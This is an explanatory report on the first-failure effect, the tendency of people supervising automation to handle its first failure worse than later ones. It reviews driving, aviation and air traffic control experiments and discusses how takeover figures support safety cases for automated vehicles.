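# The first-failure effect and how far takeover experiments can support safety arguments

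## Why safety arguments depend on people taking over

The first-failure effect is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to handle its first failure worse than later ones. Evidence for it comes from studies of pilots, air traffic controllers, control-room operators and drivers. The effect matters because many automated systems are safe only if someone takes over when the automation reaches its limits, so a safety argument for such a system needs a figure for how quickly and reliably people do that. Most of the available figures come from experiments in which participants expect something to go wrong and meet several failures within an hour or two, whereas a driver on a real road may go years without meeting one.

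This worry predates automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to remove the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the jobs they can't automate, chiefly watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at control and then has to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

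### Seven seconds on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. The automation steers by the lane markings, which stop where roadworks begin ahead. The car's cameras detect this when the last marking is 233 metres away, or seven seconds at that speed. The car sounds a chime and displays a message telling the driver to take the wheel, and after the seven seconds the automation will stop steering.

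The chime and message are a takeover request. A takeover happens when a person resumes control from automation, whether or not a request came first. The time budget runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until it is too late to act. Here it is seven seconds. Takeover time starts at the same point and ends when the person first steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) used essentially this definition of takeover time to pool results from 129 studies.

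During the takeover time, the driver has to notice the chime and look up, understand that the lane is about to end, choose between braking and following the temporary lane, and then get hands and feet into place and act. Any of these steps can be slow, and the driver may also never notice the chime. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, a study of pilots' responses to rare events, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) stress that people often miss unexpected events, even fairly conspicuous ones. Someone who never responds has no takeover time to include in an average, so researchers also report a miss rate, the share of events that people fail to notice.

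Studies also differ on when take-over time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers interpret the international standard's phrase "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop measuring when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, typically a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down. The term "take-over time" is also used inconsistently. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) found that an influential 2013 paper used it for the time budget, which is the interval between the request and the critical event. A "take-over time of seven seconds" in the literature could therefore mean the time the driver needed or the time the car allowed,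 so anyone citing it should check which is meant.

The driver in the example may read because the car offers conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the scale most researchers use, set by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3, the driver only has to respond to requests to take over. Under partial automation, Level 2, the car may steer and brake in the same way, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in at once.

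The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 shows in a silent failure, which the automation does not signal. Suppose the system misreads a half-erased old marking as the edge of the lane and steers the car gently towards the barrier. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch the error, but a Level 3 driver has no reason to be watching the road. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) similarly distinguishes system limits, where the car requests that the driver take over, from malfunctions, which occur suddenly and within the conditions the system is meant to handle. This report counts both as failures, following the field's broad usage, which also includes automation that works as designed but does something its user did not expect.

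### Where the driver becomes a number

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the motorway car, the argument might be that the cameras detect the end of the markings at least seven seconds ahead, the takeover request always sounds, the driver takes over within seven seconds, and if the driver does not, the car slows to a stop by itself (a minimal-risk manoeuvre). A manufacturer can test the cameras, the takeover request and the emergency stop thousands of times. The remaining claim, that the driver takes over within seven seconds, is about human behaviour, and supporting it requires an estimate of how often drivers do so.

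In the simplest version the number goes into a product:

crashes per hour = (requests per hour) × P(takeover time > time budget) × P(crash, given a late takeover)

As an invented example, suppose the car makes one takeover request per 100 hours, 1% of drivers respond too late, and the emergency stop then fails to prevent a crash one time in 100. The car would crash once per million hours. If 10% of drivers responded too late, it would crash ten times per million hours. An error in the estimated share of drivers who respond too late therefore changes the estimated crash rate by the same factor, and more camera testing will not reveal the error.

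The product depends on the share of drivers in the slow tail, and a mean gives little information about that share. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most people fairly quick and a minority much slower. They warn that a time budget based on the mean will leave slower drivers short of time. Martens and Zhang (2020) made the same point about their own figures in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on the meta-analysis. They noted that the figures were means, that individual times could have been much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

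The obvious remedy is a longer time budget, at least as long as drivers need to take over. Liang and colleagues propose setting it at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. But camera range limits how early the car can request a takeover, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget, so a takeover time measured under one budget cannot be applied unchanged to another. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies, by Eriksson and Stanton, in which the most common budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds and the mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. Those means do not separate people's first takeovers from later ones.

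Published budgets also often run until the car would reach the obstacle, so they include time when it is already too late to stop by braking. Suppose a stationary lorry is where the roadworks begin, and the driver can only brake. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and so must start within 4.9 seconds of the request, though a paper might report the budget as seven seconds.

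### What counts as a first-failure effect

The usual description of the first-failure effect comes from Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University who has worked on automation in aviation for decades. In a talk to NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), he described the human response to an automation failure as "particularly poor the first time automation fails", because that failure is totally unexpected. He expects the drop in performance to be steeper at a higher degree of automation, where the machine does more of the perceiving, deciding and acting.

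His sentence contains an observation and an explanation, which are best kept separate. A first failure is the first time a particular person encounters a failure of a particular automated system. The first-failure effect occurs when people detect or respond to that failure worse than they do later, comparable ones. The failures must be comparable because if the first event in an experiment is a lorry across the lane and the second is a faded marking, a difference in performance may have nothing to do with order. This definition leaves open whether surprise causes the effect.

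Three comparisons tend to run together in discussions of the effect.

| Comparison | What changes | What has to stay the same | On the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First against later failures | How many failures the driver has already met | The event, the time budget, the instructions | The same roadworks for the first time and for the fourth |
| Unexpected against expected failures | What the driver knows beforehand | The event, the time budget, the number of earlier failures | Two drivers at their first roadworks, one of whom read a warning that morning |
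| Long against short exposure | How long, and through how many trouble-free trips, the driver has used the system | The event, the time budget, the warnings, the absence of earlier failures | First roadworks after twenty minutes of use or after six months |

On real roads, order, expectation and exposure usually change together, since a driver's first failure is also likely to be unexpected and to follow a long quiet spell. An experimenter can separate them, at least partly. Giving every participant twenty minutes of smooth simulator driving and then five takeover requests can show an effect of order but not of exposure, because everyone had the same twenty minutes. Warning half of a group before their only failure isolates expectation. Order is the hardest to isolate, because a person who has just experienced one failure will usually expect another, whatever instructions they were given.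 They have also practised the manoeuvre and learned what the takeover chime means.

Wickens and colleagues' 2009 study shows how easily comparisons of order and surprise can be mixed up. They sorted events in flight simulators into "black swans", which were truly surprising, such as a hazard on the last landing of a trouble-free series, and "gray swans", which were merely unexpected. In their analysis, a black swan was always the first or only such event and a gray swan was always a later one, so order and surprise changed together. One of their examples of a gray swan is a system that fails late in the experiment after a different system has already failed. Under this report's definition, that is still a first failure, although the person facing it has reason to be on guard.

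A cleaner test of expectation keeps the type of emergency constant and varies the warning. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes an experiment in which 22 general aviation pilots each faced an aerodynamic stall twice and an engine failure twice in a simulator. A pre-flight briefing warned them of one stall and one engine failure but not the others. However, one event in each pair has to come second, so unless the order is balanced across pilots, the effect of practice can be mistaken for the benefit of a warning.

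In practice, too, how much a failure surprises someone does not always depend on whether it is their first. In the slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens recommends letting people experience a failure during training, so that one in service will not be their first. This remedy is plausible, but a driver who saw a simulated failure on the day of purchase and none for the next three years may be as surprised as anyone by a real one. Conversely, participants who know from the instructions, a practice run or the setting that a failure is likely will half expect even the first one. An experiment full of these forewarned participants may find little difference between first and later failures for that reason alone.

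### Complacency and lost skill

Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that has so far been reliable. A Level 2 driver who looks at a phone is complacent whether or not anything fails, and may still be complacent at the fifth failure. Eye movements can reveal complacency before any failure, while the first-failure effect appears only when responses to the first failure are compared with responses to later ones. The effect can also occur without complacency. A Level 3 driver reading a book is doing what the design allows, but may still respond poorly to the first takeover request because the sound is unfamiliar and the situation takes a second or two to understand.

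Loss of manual skill can make a takeover worse without making it slower. A driver who has hardly steered for a year might grab the wheel within a second and then swing the car across two lanes. Takeover time would not reveal this problem, and Martens and Zhang state that their meta-analysis covered the time of takeovers and not their quality. Skill also fades over months, so a simulator session of an hour or two cannot produce the loss. A single failure will not restore the skill, so the second takeover could be about as rough as the first.

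Wickens treats complacency, poor understanding of what the automation is doing and loss of skill as parts of one syndrome, and they may well be inseparable in an accident. A safety case has to separate them because the remedies differ. For example, a camera that checks where the driver is looking may help with complacency, but it doesn't help someone who has forgotten how to handle the car.

### Whose takeover?

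A result's external validity is how far it holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) warned in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* that the pilots available for simulator trials of new cockpit procedures will not be typical of those who eventually use the procedures. Liang and colleagues compared an average time of 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, with the average of 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, whose studies nearly all used driving simulators. Neither average separates first failures from later ones, and the difference could come from the drivers, the situations or how each group measured time.

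Pooling first and later failures can by itself make the estimated crash rate much too low. Suppose each participant in an experiment takes over six times, and 10% are too late at the first takeover but only 1% at each of the other five. The pooled figure is 2.5%. In service, however, failures are so rare that nearly every one is the user's first. Wickens's slides give the example of a failure with a rate of 0.1% in the population, which the typical user never experiences. The figure that applies is therefore 10%, which makes the crash rate in the product above four times as high as the pooled figure would suggest.

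The right mixture of first and later takeovers depends on the failure. Someone who commutes past the same roadworks every morning will soon be used to that takeover request, so the later takeovers are the relevant ones. First takeovers matter more for a failure the same commuter may never have seen, such as the car following a false lane marking without warning. A safety case should therefore state whether a takeover figure describes a volunteer who has dealt with three failures in one afternoon or a driver who has used the system for two years and never seen it fail.

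## Laboratory tasks in which automation fails once

In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide exactly when the automation fails and what people know beforehand. The experimenter usually starts by teaching a volunteer, often a student, a simplified supervisory job on a computer, such as watching radar tracks or running a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid then helps with the job and makes no mistakes for a while, perhaps five events or several hours. Then it fails, usually without any signal. The experimenter records whether the volunteer notices and how quickly, or whether the volunteer follows the aid's bad advice.

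Many of these experiments end with that failure. They measure how people handle a first failure, and researchers can compare this with how people perform when the aid is right or when they never had an aid. But the experiments cannot show a first-failure effect, because they don't test whether the same people would handle a second failure better.

The term goes back to experiments on target cueing for soldiers that James Merlo, Christopher Wickens and Michelle Yeh ran around 1999 and 2000. In a cueing experiment, a display marks where a target is supposed to be, and the mark is sometimes wrong. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain while also doing a kind of map-reading task. Yeh and Wickens varied cue reliability, scene detail and whether people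 steered through the terrain themselves, and examined how much attention and trust people gave the cues. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) later compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. This work was mainly about how to display information, and the first wrong cue was one event among many, occurring at most once per person and so at most 16 times in the 2000 study.

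Aviation psychologists came to single-failure experiments differently, after studying repeated failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting repeated automation failures if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. The researchers took this as evidence of complacency. An experiment with only one failure is closer to what pilots usually encounter, and participants have not been put on guard by an earlier failure.

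### Experiments with a single failure

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, placed one failure in either the first or the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session. One group did three flight-simulation tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watch-keeping task. In the three-task group, more people noticed an early failure than a late one. The engine-only group did equally well at both times. The three-task group was also worse at noticing the automation's failure than people were at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control.

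Time on task, rather than complacency growing with exposure, may explain much of the decline from early to late, because the people doing the simple watch-keeping task declined too. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the design to three sessions, in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. This gave participants more time to get used to the automation, though still very little compared with a working life. Molloy and Parasuraman's design can't show a first-failure effect, because no participant met a second failure.

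Automation can also fail by giving wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. In the first, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor. The next day, 42 of them worked with one of three decision aids and the other 14 worked without one. An alarm announced every fault, the aid named a cause, and the student could check it by opening the tank and valve readings. The aids differed in how much of the repair they took over.

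After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted it, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three aids, a difference that could easily be chance. The experimenters had told all the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. Most did check, and 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

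Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people use a perfect aid for several trials of a process-control simulation. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group none, while a control group worked without an aid from the start. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice, which made people slower and somewhat less accurate. Using separate groups kept the two errors equally unexpected, whereas earlier comparisons had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. This experiment, again, measures only first failures, but it suggests that a safety case should not use a figure for one type of failure to cover another, such as using data on cars that stop steering to predict what drivers do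 when a car steers the wrong way.

In his 2021 talk, Wickens described two more experiments of this kind. In the first, participants moved a simulated robotic arm, modelled on one that astronauts train for, past obstacles to a target. They steered by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice with perfect automation and six trouble-free trials, the seventh trial used wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards failed too. Wickens measured performance on this trial by collisions with the table and entries into a no-go zone. The autopilot had given the best results while everything worked, but it gave the worst on the seventh trial. People following the guidance line did only slightly worse than those steering by hand. Since the people steering by hand also received wrong coordinates,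 they make a reasonable comparison group.

In the second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience worked through several blocks with an aid whose advice on separating aircraft was always right. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would solve one conflict but create another. People resolved far fewer conflicts on this trial than when the aid was right, although the drop was much smaller for the half who had a display of the aircraft's vertical positions.

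Wickens calls this drop a "first failure cost", which is easy to confuse with the first-failure effect. He measured it against trials on which the aid was right, so it includes the difficulty of coping with any wrong advice as well as any added effect of the failure being the first. A designer can use it to estimate how much worse performance gets when the aid fails, but not how much a person would improve by the second or third failure.

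In all these experiments, the automation performed well and then failed. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) varied what people expected without changing what they had experienced. In a simulated air traffic control task, the automation failed to detect and resolve exactly one conflict. The instructions described its reliability as either constant or variable, and the failure came when participants expected reliability to be either high or low. People detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. Trust nevertheless grew with time on the task before the failure.

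This isolates the effect of expectation, since no participant had experienced an earlier failure. It also shows how sensitive first-failure figures are to the briefing. Two laboratories could get different miss rates with the same simulator and the same failure because one described the automation as less reliable.

Screen design also matters. In 2025, the same laboratory, at the University of Western Australia, gave 192 people a single automation failure each. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft in or near conflict, some had automation that resolved conflicts, and some had both. When people had both and only the resolving automation failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving automation alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When people had only the highlighting and it failed, their miss rate was 42 points higher than that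 of people whose resolving automation failed. This suggests that more automation doesn't always make the first failure worse, since people missed the most conflicts when the simpler aid failed. They seem to have stopped looking at aircraft that the aid had not highlighted.

### First failures against later ones

A simple way to look for a first-failure effect is to make an aid fail twice in one session and compare how people respond. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, did this for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and their results show how such a comparison can go wrong. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. Twenty had an aid that pointed out aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The aid missed one conflict about a quarter of an hour into the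 session and another near the end. The other 20 students had no aid and had to find the same conflicts themselves.

| Mean detection time | Conflict near the start | Conflict near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Aided students (the aid missed both conflicts) | 28.2 s | 26.0 s |
| Unaided students | 14.1 s | 23.9 s |

The aided students were 14.1 seconds slower than the unaided students at the first failure but only 2.1 seconds slower at the second. The aided students' own times improved by only about two seconds, a negligible first-failure effect, but the unaided students became almost ten seconds slower over the same two hours, which Thackray and Touchstone attributed to fatigue. Fatigue may therefore have hidden an improvement of about 12 seconds in the aided group. This is uncertain because they tested the difference between the groups at each point, finding it significant only at the first,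 but did not test whether the difference changed. The aid may also have reduced its users' fatigue, although the two groups rated their tiredness about the same.

At the first failure, the aided students' times were also heavily skewed, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds, compared with 7 for the unaided students. A slow minority probably accounted for part of the difference in means, and that group matters most for a safety case.

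Every student in both groups, however, found the conflict near the start, whereas five of the 20 aided students and four of the 20 unaided students missed the one near the end. The unaided students had no automation to rely on and declined almost as much, so the aided group's misses alone don't show that people handle later automation failures worse than first ones. Here too, the experimenters had forewarned the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and told them that backing it up was an important part of the job.

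The second Berlin experiment controlled for fatigue by testing first and second failures at the same point in the session. Manzey and colleagues divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22, all using the aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Two groups worked for 30 minutes and two worked for two hours. At each duration, one group received a wrong diagnosis at the start and the other did not. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis, which was the first failure for 44 students and the second for the other 44. The experimenters had told everyone to expect a longer session, so nobody could guess when it would end.

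| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is good evidence of a first-failure effect, because the two groups in each row differed only in whether the aid had already failed once. The students' checking habits are further evidence. In the two-hour sessions, those who had met an early failure later opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The students who had met the early failure kept up this checking throughout the session, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

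The evidence rests on only 11 errors, so it is weaker than the totals make it look. Manzey and colleagues report a significance level below 0.03 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 0.049 for the same table, and would have given about 0.09 if one of the nine students had rejected the wrong diagnosis. Most of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students went wrong at a first failure and two at a second. These longer sessions are closer to real use, but with 22 people in a group, the smaller difference could mean that the effect fades with exposure or could just be noise.

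Longer exposure did not make the first failure worse either. Six of 22 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20 correct ones. That difference is also small enough to be chance, but it goes against the idea that a longer record of success makes people more careless, and Manzey and colleagues had expected a different result. Molloy and Parasuraman may have found a decline when the Berlin group did not because an alarm alerted the Berlin students to every fault, so they had to judge a diagnosis rather than notice a silent failure while their attention drifted.

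The 20% also cannot serve as a general figure for first failures. The same type of aid misled five of 14 students in the first Berlin experiment, and Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies from their group in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) is an earlier conference report on the same 88 students, so treating it as further confirmation of the effect would count one experiment twice.

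An experiment in which automation fails several times does not necessarily compare the first failure with later ones. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students each did 90 minutes of simulated air traffic control with automation that handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the missed ones than students whose automation only highlighted aircraft, though the two groups resolved similar shares of them. These results pool all six failures, which came at a rate of two every half-hour. Five of the six were later failures, so the 12.1-second difference mostly reflects responses by students who already knew from experience that the automation could fail.

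That study tested whether a person's state predicts how well they take over. People were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had just reported more workload or fatigue than usual for them. They were more likely to resolve it when they reported more trust than usual, which conflicts with any simple account in which trust leads to complacency. An earlier study by the same group, in which 102 students used the automation that resolved conflicts, had linked rising trust to slower responses, but the new study did not replicate this. The fatigue findings also matter when comparing first and later failures, because people's state changes over the 90 minutes in which failures accumulate.

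### When a second failure follows at once

*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016) found that people reacted more slowly to a second automation failure than to the first, a delay psychologists call cognitive lock-up. The 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions, and the experiment varied whether a further failure followed the initial one. Participants with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster, and this advantage was larger at the second failure.

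The gap between failures was much longer in the Berlin experiment, so this result may not contradict the Berlin one as directly as it appears to. In Berlin, at least five correct diagnoses separated the two failures. By the second failure, the students had long since finished with the first and knew from experience that the aid could be wrong. In Jipp's design, the next failure follows immediately, while the person may still be working on the first problem. Having to switch problems can then offset any benefit from being on guard.

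The first-failure effect also requires the two failures to be comparable, but people meet the first while calmly monitoring and the second in the middle of a disturbance. If the second failure affects a different automated function, it may even be the person's first failure of that function. An experiment that varied the time between the failures from a few seconds to several hours could show when the disadvantage ends and the benefit of experience begins.

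For a safety case, this means the number of earlier failures is not enough to determine which takeover figure applies. Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera, so that the car loses track of the lane and, two seconds later, of the vehicle ahead. By then the driver has experienced one failure, but it would be a mistake to use the faster times of people whose last failure was half an hour ago. The robotic-arm experiment had a similar complication because the guidance and the hazard warning failed on the same trial.

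### One first failure per person

Samples of first failures are small because each person can supply only one. Psychologists normally handle erratic responses by averaging many measurements of the same person. Griffiths and colleagues could do this for missed conflicts in general, since 204 students met 1,224 of them, but only 204 of those were first failures. In their data, about 85% of the variation in response times, and 63% of the variation in whether people resolved the conflict, was between the same person's responses to different failures. A student's response to one failure is therefore a poor guide to how that student usually responds.

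The Berlin totals leave the true error rates uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% for nine errors among 44 people, and about 1% to 15% for two among 44. If the true rates were 20% at a first failure and 5% at a second, an experiment would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were 10% and 5%, it would need about 435 in each group.

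Safety cases usually need to rule out much smaller miss rates. When nobody in a sample misses a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of people. Showing that fewer than 1% of people miss a first failure would therefore take about 300 participants who are new to the system, none of whom miss it. In the second Berlin experiment, each participant came in on three separate days and was paid €70 in total. At that rate, 300 people would require 900 visits and €21,000 in fees to test one type of failure with one version of the aid. Later failures are far cheaper to study because the same trained person can be tested on several in an afternoon.

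Experimenters usually handle order effects by counterbalancing, so that half the participants meet event A before event B and the other half meet them in reverse. This works for comparing a false lane marking with a missing one, but not for comparing first failures with second ones, because the first always comes before the second. Adding participants would not solve this problem. Practice and fatigue can also offset each other by the second failure, as they may have done for Thackray and Touchstone's aided students.

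An unaided control group helps by showing how much people change over the session anyway, and whether one event was harder than the other. The Berlin design is stronger because both groups face the same test at the same time, but the students who had met an early failure had also practised dealing with a wrong diagnosis once. They had already trained for hours in diagnosing faults by hand, so the extra practice probably added little skill. In tasks with less training, it could account for much of the improvement.

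None of these methods lengthens the exposure. Manzey and colleagues point out that people develop habits of relying on automation over months and years in real work, while their experiments had to simulate this within hours. They could not say how far this affected the size of their results. Thackray and Touchstone, facing the same problem in 1989, thought that definitive answers might need long field studies, with rare failures introduced into real or highly realistic work.

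## Why the first failure is handled worse

The students in the second Berlin experiment were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if it was the aid's first error, but that result doesn't explain why. Four explanations could apply to the motorway driver whose car starts steering towards the barrier. The driver may not be looking at the road, or may see the car drift but not believe the automation could be wrong. The driver may also realise something is wrong but not understand what the car is doing, or may understand it but never have practised taking the wheel from a car that is steering itself.

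The explanations concern different steps of the response. *Lessons Lost*, a paper on failure detection from the research organisation MITRE, cites a 1976 scheme by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. An operator who misunderstands how the system works can make errors at each step. The explanations also imply different things about later failures, which matters when choosing a takeover figure for a safety case.

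| Explanation | Failures it should affect most | Would an earlier failure of another kind help? | How the disadvantage could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little looking | Silent, inconspicuous ones | Yes, if the person then watches the right place | Within minutes, as attention drifts |
| Disbelief | Ones with signs that are easy to explain away | Yes, because any failure shows that the system can fail | Gradually, as good trips restore confidence |
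| Poor understanding | Unfamiliar ones, even with a warning | Not much | Slowly, through forgetting |
| No practice | Ones that need a difficult manoeuvre | Only if it needed the same response | Over months, as skill fades |

Several of these causes may operate at once. The first two are especially hard to separate, because someone who thinks a failure is impossible has little reason to look for one.

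### Looking and noticing

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. This fits Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people who only had to monitor the engines were as good at noticing a late failure as an early one.

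Wickens and colleagues used a computer model of attention, called N-SEEV, to predict how often pilots miss an unexpected event. The letters stand for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. The model starts with routine scanning, in which a simulated eye moves around the cockpit and the view outside, fixing on two places per second. Each place attracts the eye according to a weighted sum:

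attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a place stands out from its background. Effort increases with the distance the eye has to move to reach it. Expectancy depends on how often something changes there, and value is the importance of the pilot's task multiplied by the place's relevance to that task. A pilot flying by instruments therefore looks often at the attitude indicator, which changes constantly and matters a great deal.

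The model then adds an event, usually a grey circle appearing outside the window, and records how long the eye takes to land on it. Wickens and colleagues set the event's expectancy to zero for a first failure and to 0.2 for a later one. A run counts as a miss if the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, or about 15 fixations. The eye may be anywhere when the event begins, so the time varies from run to run. Wickens and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times and used the share of misses as the predicted miss rate.

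A simplified calculation shows why a small loss of attention can matter so much. If each of 15 fixations had an independent 10% chance of landing on the event, all of them would miss it in 21% of runs (0.9¹⁵). If the chance were 5%, all of them would miss it in 46%.

Wickens and colleagues compared the model's predictions with miss rates pooled from flight-simulator studies under six conditions. The correlation was 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. These results are encouraging, but with only six data points, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. Wickens and colleagues set the 7.5-second limit by fitting the model to an earlier experiment on noticing changes in cockpit displays. They acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the limit beyond that fit and the fact that it also gave the best correlation with the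 pooled data. In their conference paper, they call the validation "postdictive" and accept that critics could object to their choice of conditions.

The model also underestimated how much surprise raises the miss rate. In the pooled data, the difference in miss rate between first and later events outside the window was 2.7 times as large as predicted. One of two explanations Wickens and colleagues offer is that more of the first-failure studies used a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the flight path as a tunnel on a cockpit screen and keeps pilots' eyes away from the window. If so, the display caused some of the extra misses that seemed to come from surprise.

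Their other explanation is that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. Once pilots have seen a failure, or realise that one could happen, they think of another as more or less likely. Before that, they may not consider the possibility at all. The model treats the difference as a small step on a linear scale, from 0.2 to zero, but in some theories of how people judge probabilities, such as prospect theory, the scale is not linear near zero. A steeper drop near zero would have fitted the data better, but so would removing the effect of the display, and it isn't possible to tell from the pooled data which explanation is right.

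This matters because designers may use the model where no experiment exists. Wickens and colleagues used it to predict what would happen if pilots had to keep their own distance from other aircraft by watching a traffic display. It predicted that a pilot flying alone would miss 52% of first, totally unexpected events outside the window (62% in the conference paper), or 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. If the model underestimates the effect of surprise, these figures may be too low.

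Expectation also seems to matter more when a signal is hard to see. In *Great expectations*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013) had people do a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at the edges of a display. People missed more alerts in places where alerts were unlikely, and clutter and distance from the centre of view increased misses more in those places. The study tested rare alerts, not first failures of automation, but the result suggests that the disadvantage of a first failure should be greatest when its signs are faint. A loud takeover request would help, but only with failures that the car detects.

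N-SEEV also assumes that a person who looks at an event notices it, but the Berlin experiments show that this can fail. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three, for example, said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

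Reading times in the first Berlin experiment, where the wrong diagnosis was always a first failure, suggest the same thing. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it spent the same time as when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and a camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road would not detect it.

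### Understanding and practice

A person who notices a failure may still not know what to do about it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes "automation surprises", in which a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. It also cites laboratory work in which people who had not been in control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Griffiths and colleagues report that researchers usually attribute slow takeovers to poor situation awareness, meaning the person has lost track of what is going on.

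Poor situation awareness can explain why people do worse after automation fails than if they had been in control all along. It doesn't by itself explain why drivers handle the first failure worse than the fourth, because a driver who has been reading for twenty minutes has lost track of the traffic every time. To improve, the driver has to learn something lasting from the first failure, such as what the chime means or that the car drifts left when it loses the lane markings.

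Practice can produce the same pattern even if people remain just as surprised. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of how drivers steer when automation fails without warning, cautions that repeating only a few types of failure can make participants highly practised at responding to them. Faster responses later in a session may then be weak evidence of how the same people would cope with a different failure.

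Because the Berlin students were well trained, their first-failure effect probably came mainly from attention and belief. Most drivers have no comparable training, so poor understanding and lack of practice could add to the effect for them.

### Learning that a system can fail

A calculation can show how surprising a first failure ought to be to someone who learns only from experience. This is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a new user thinks it equally likely that a system never fails or that it fails on 5% of trips. If it fails on 5% of trips, the chance of 100 good trips in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it never fails, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule, after 100 good trips:

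P(system can fail) = (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0059

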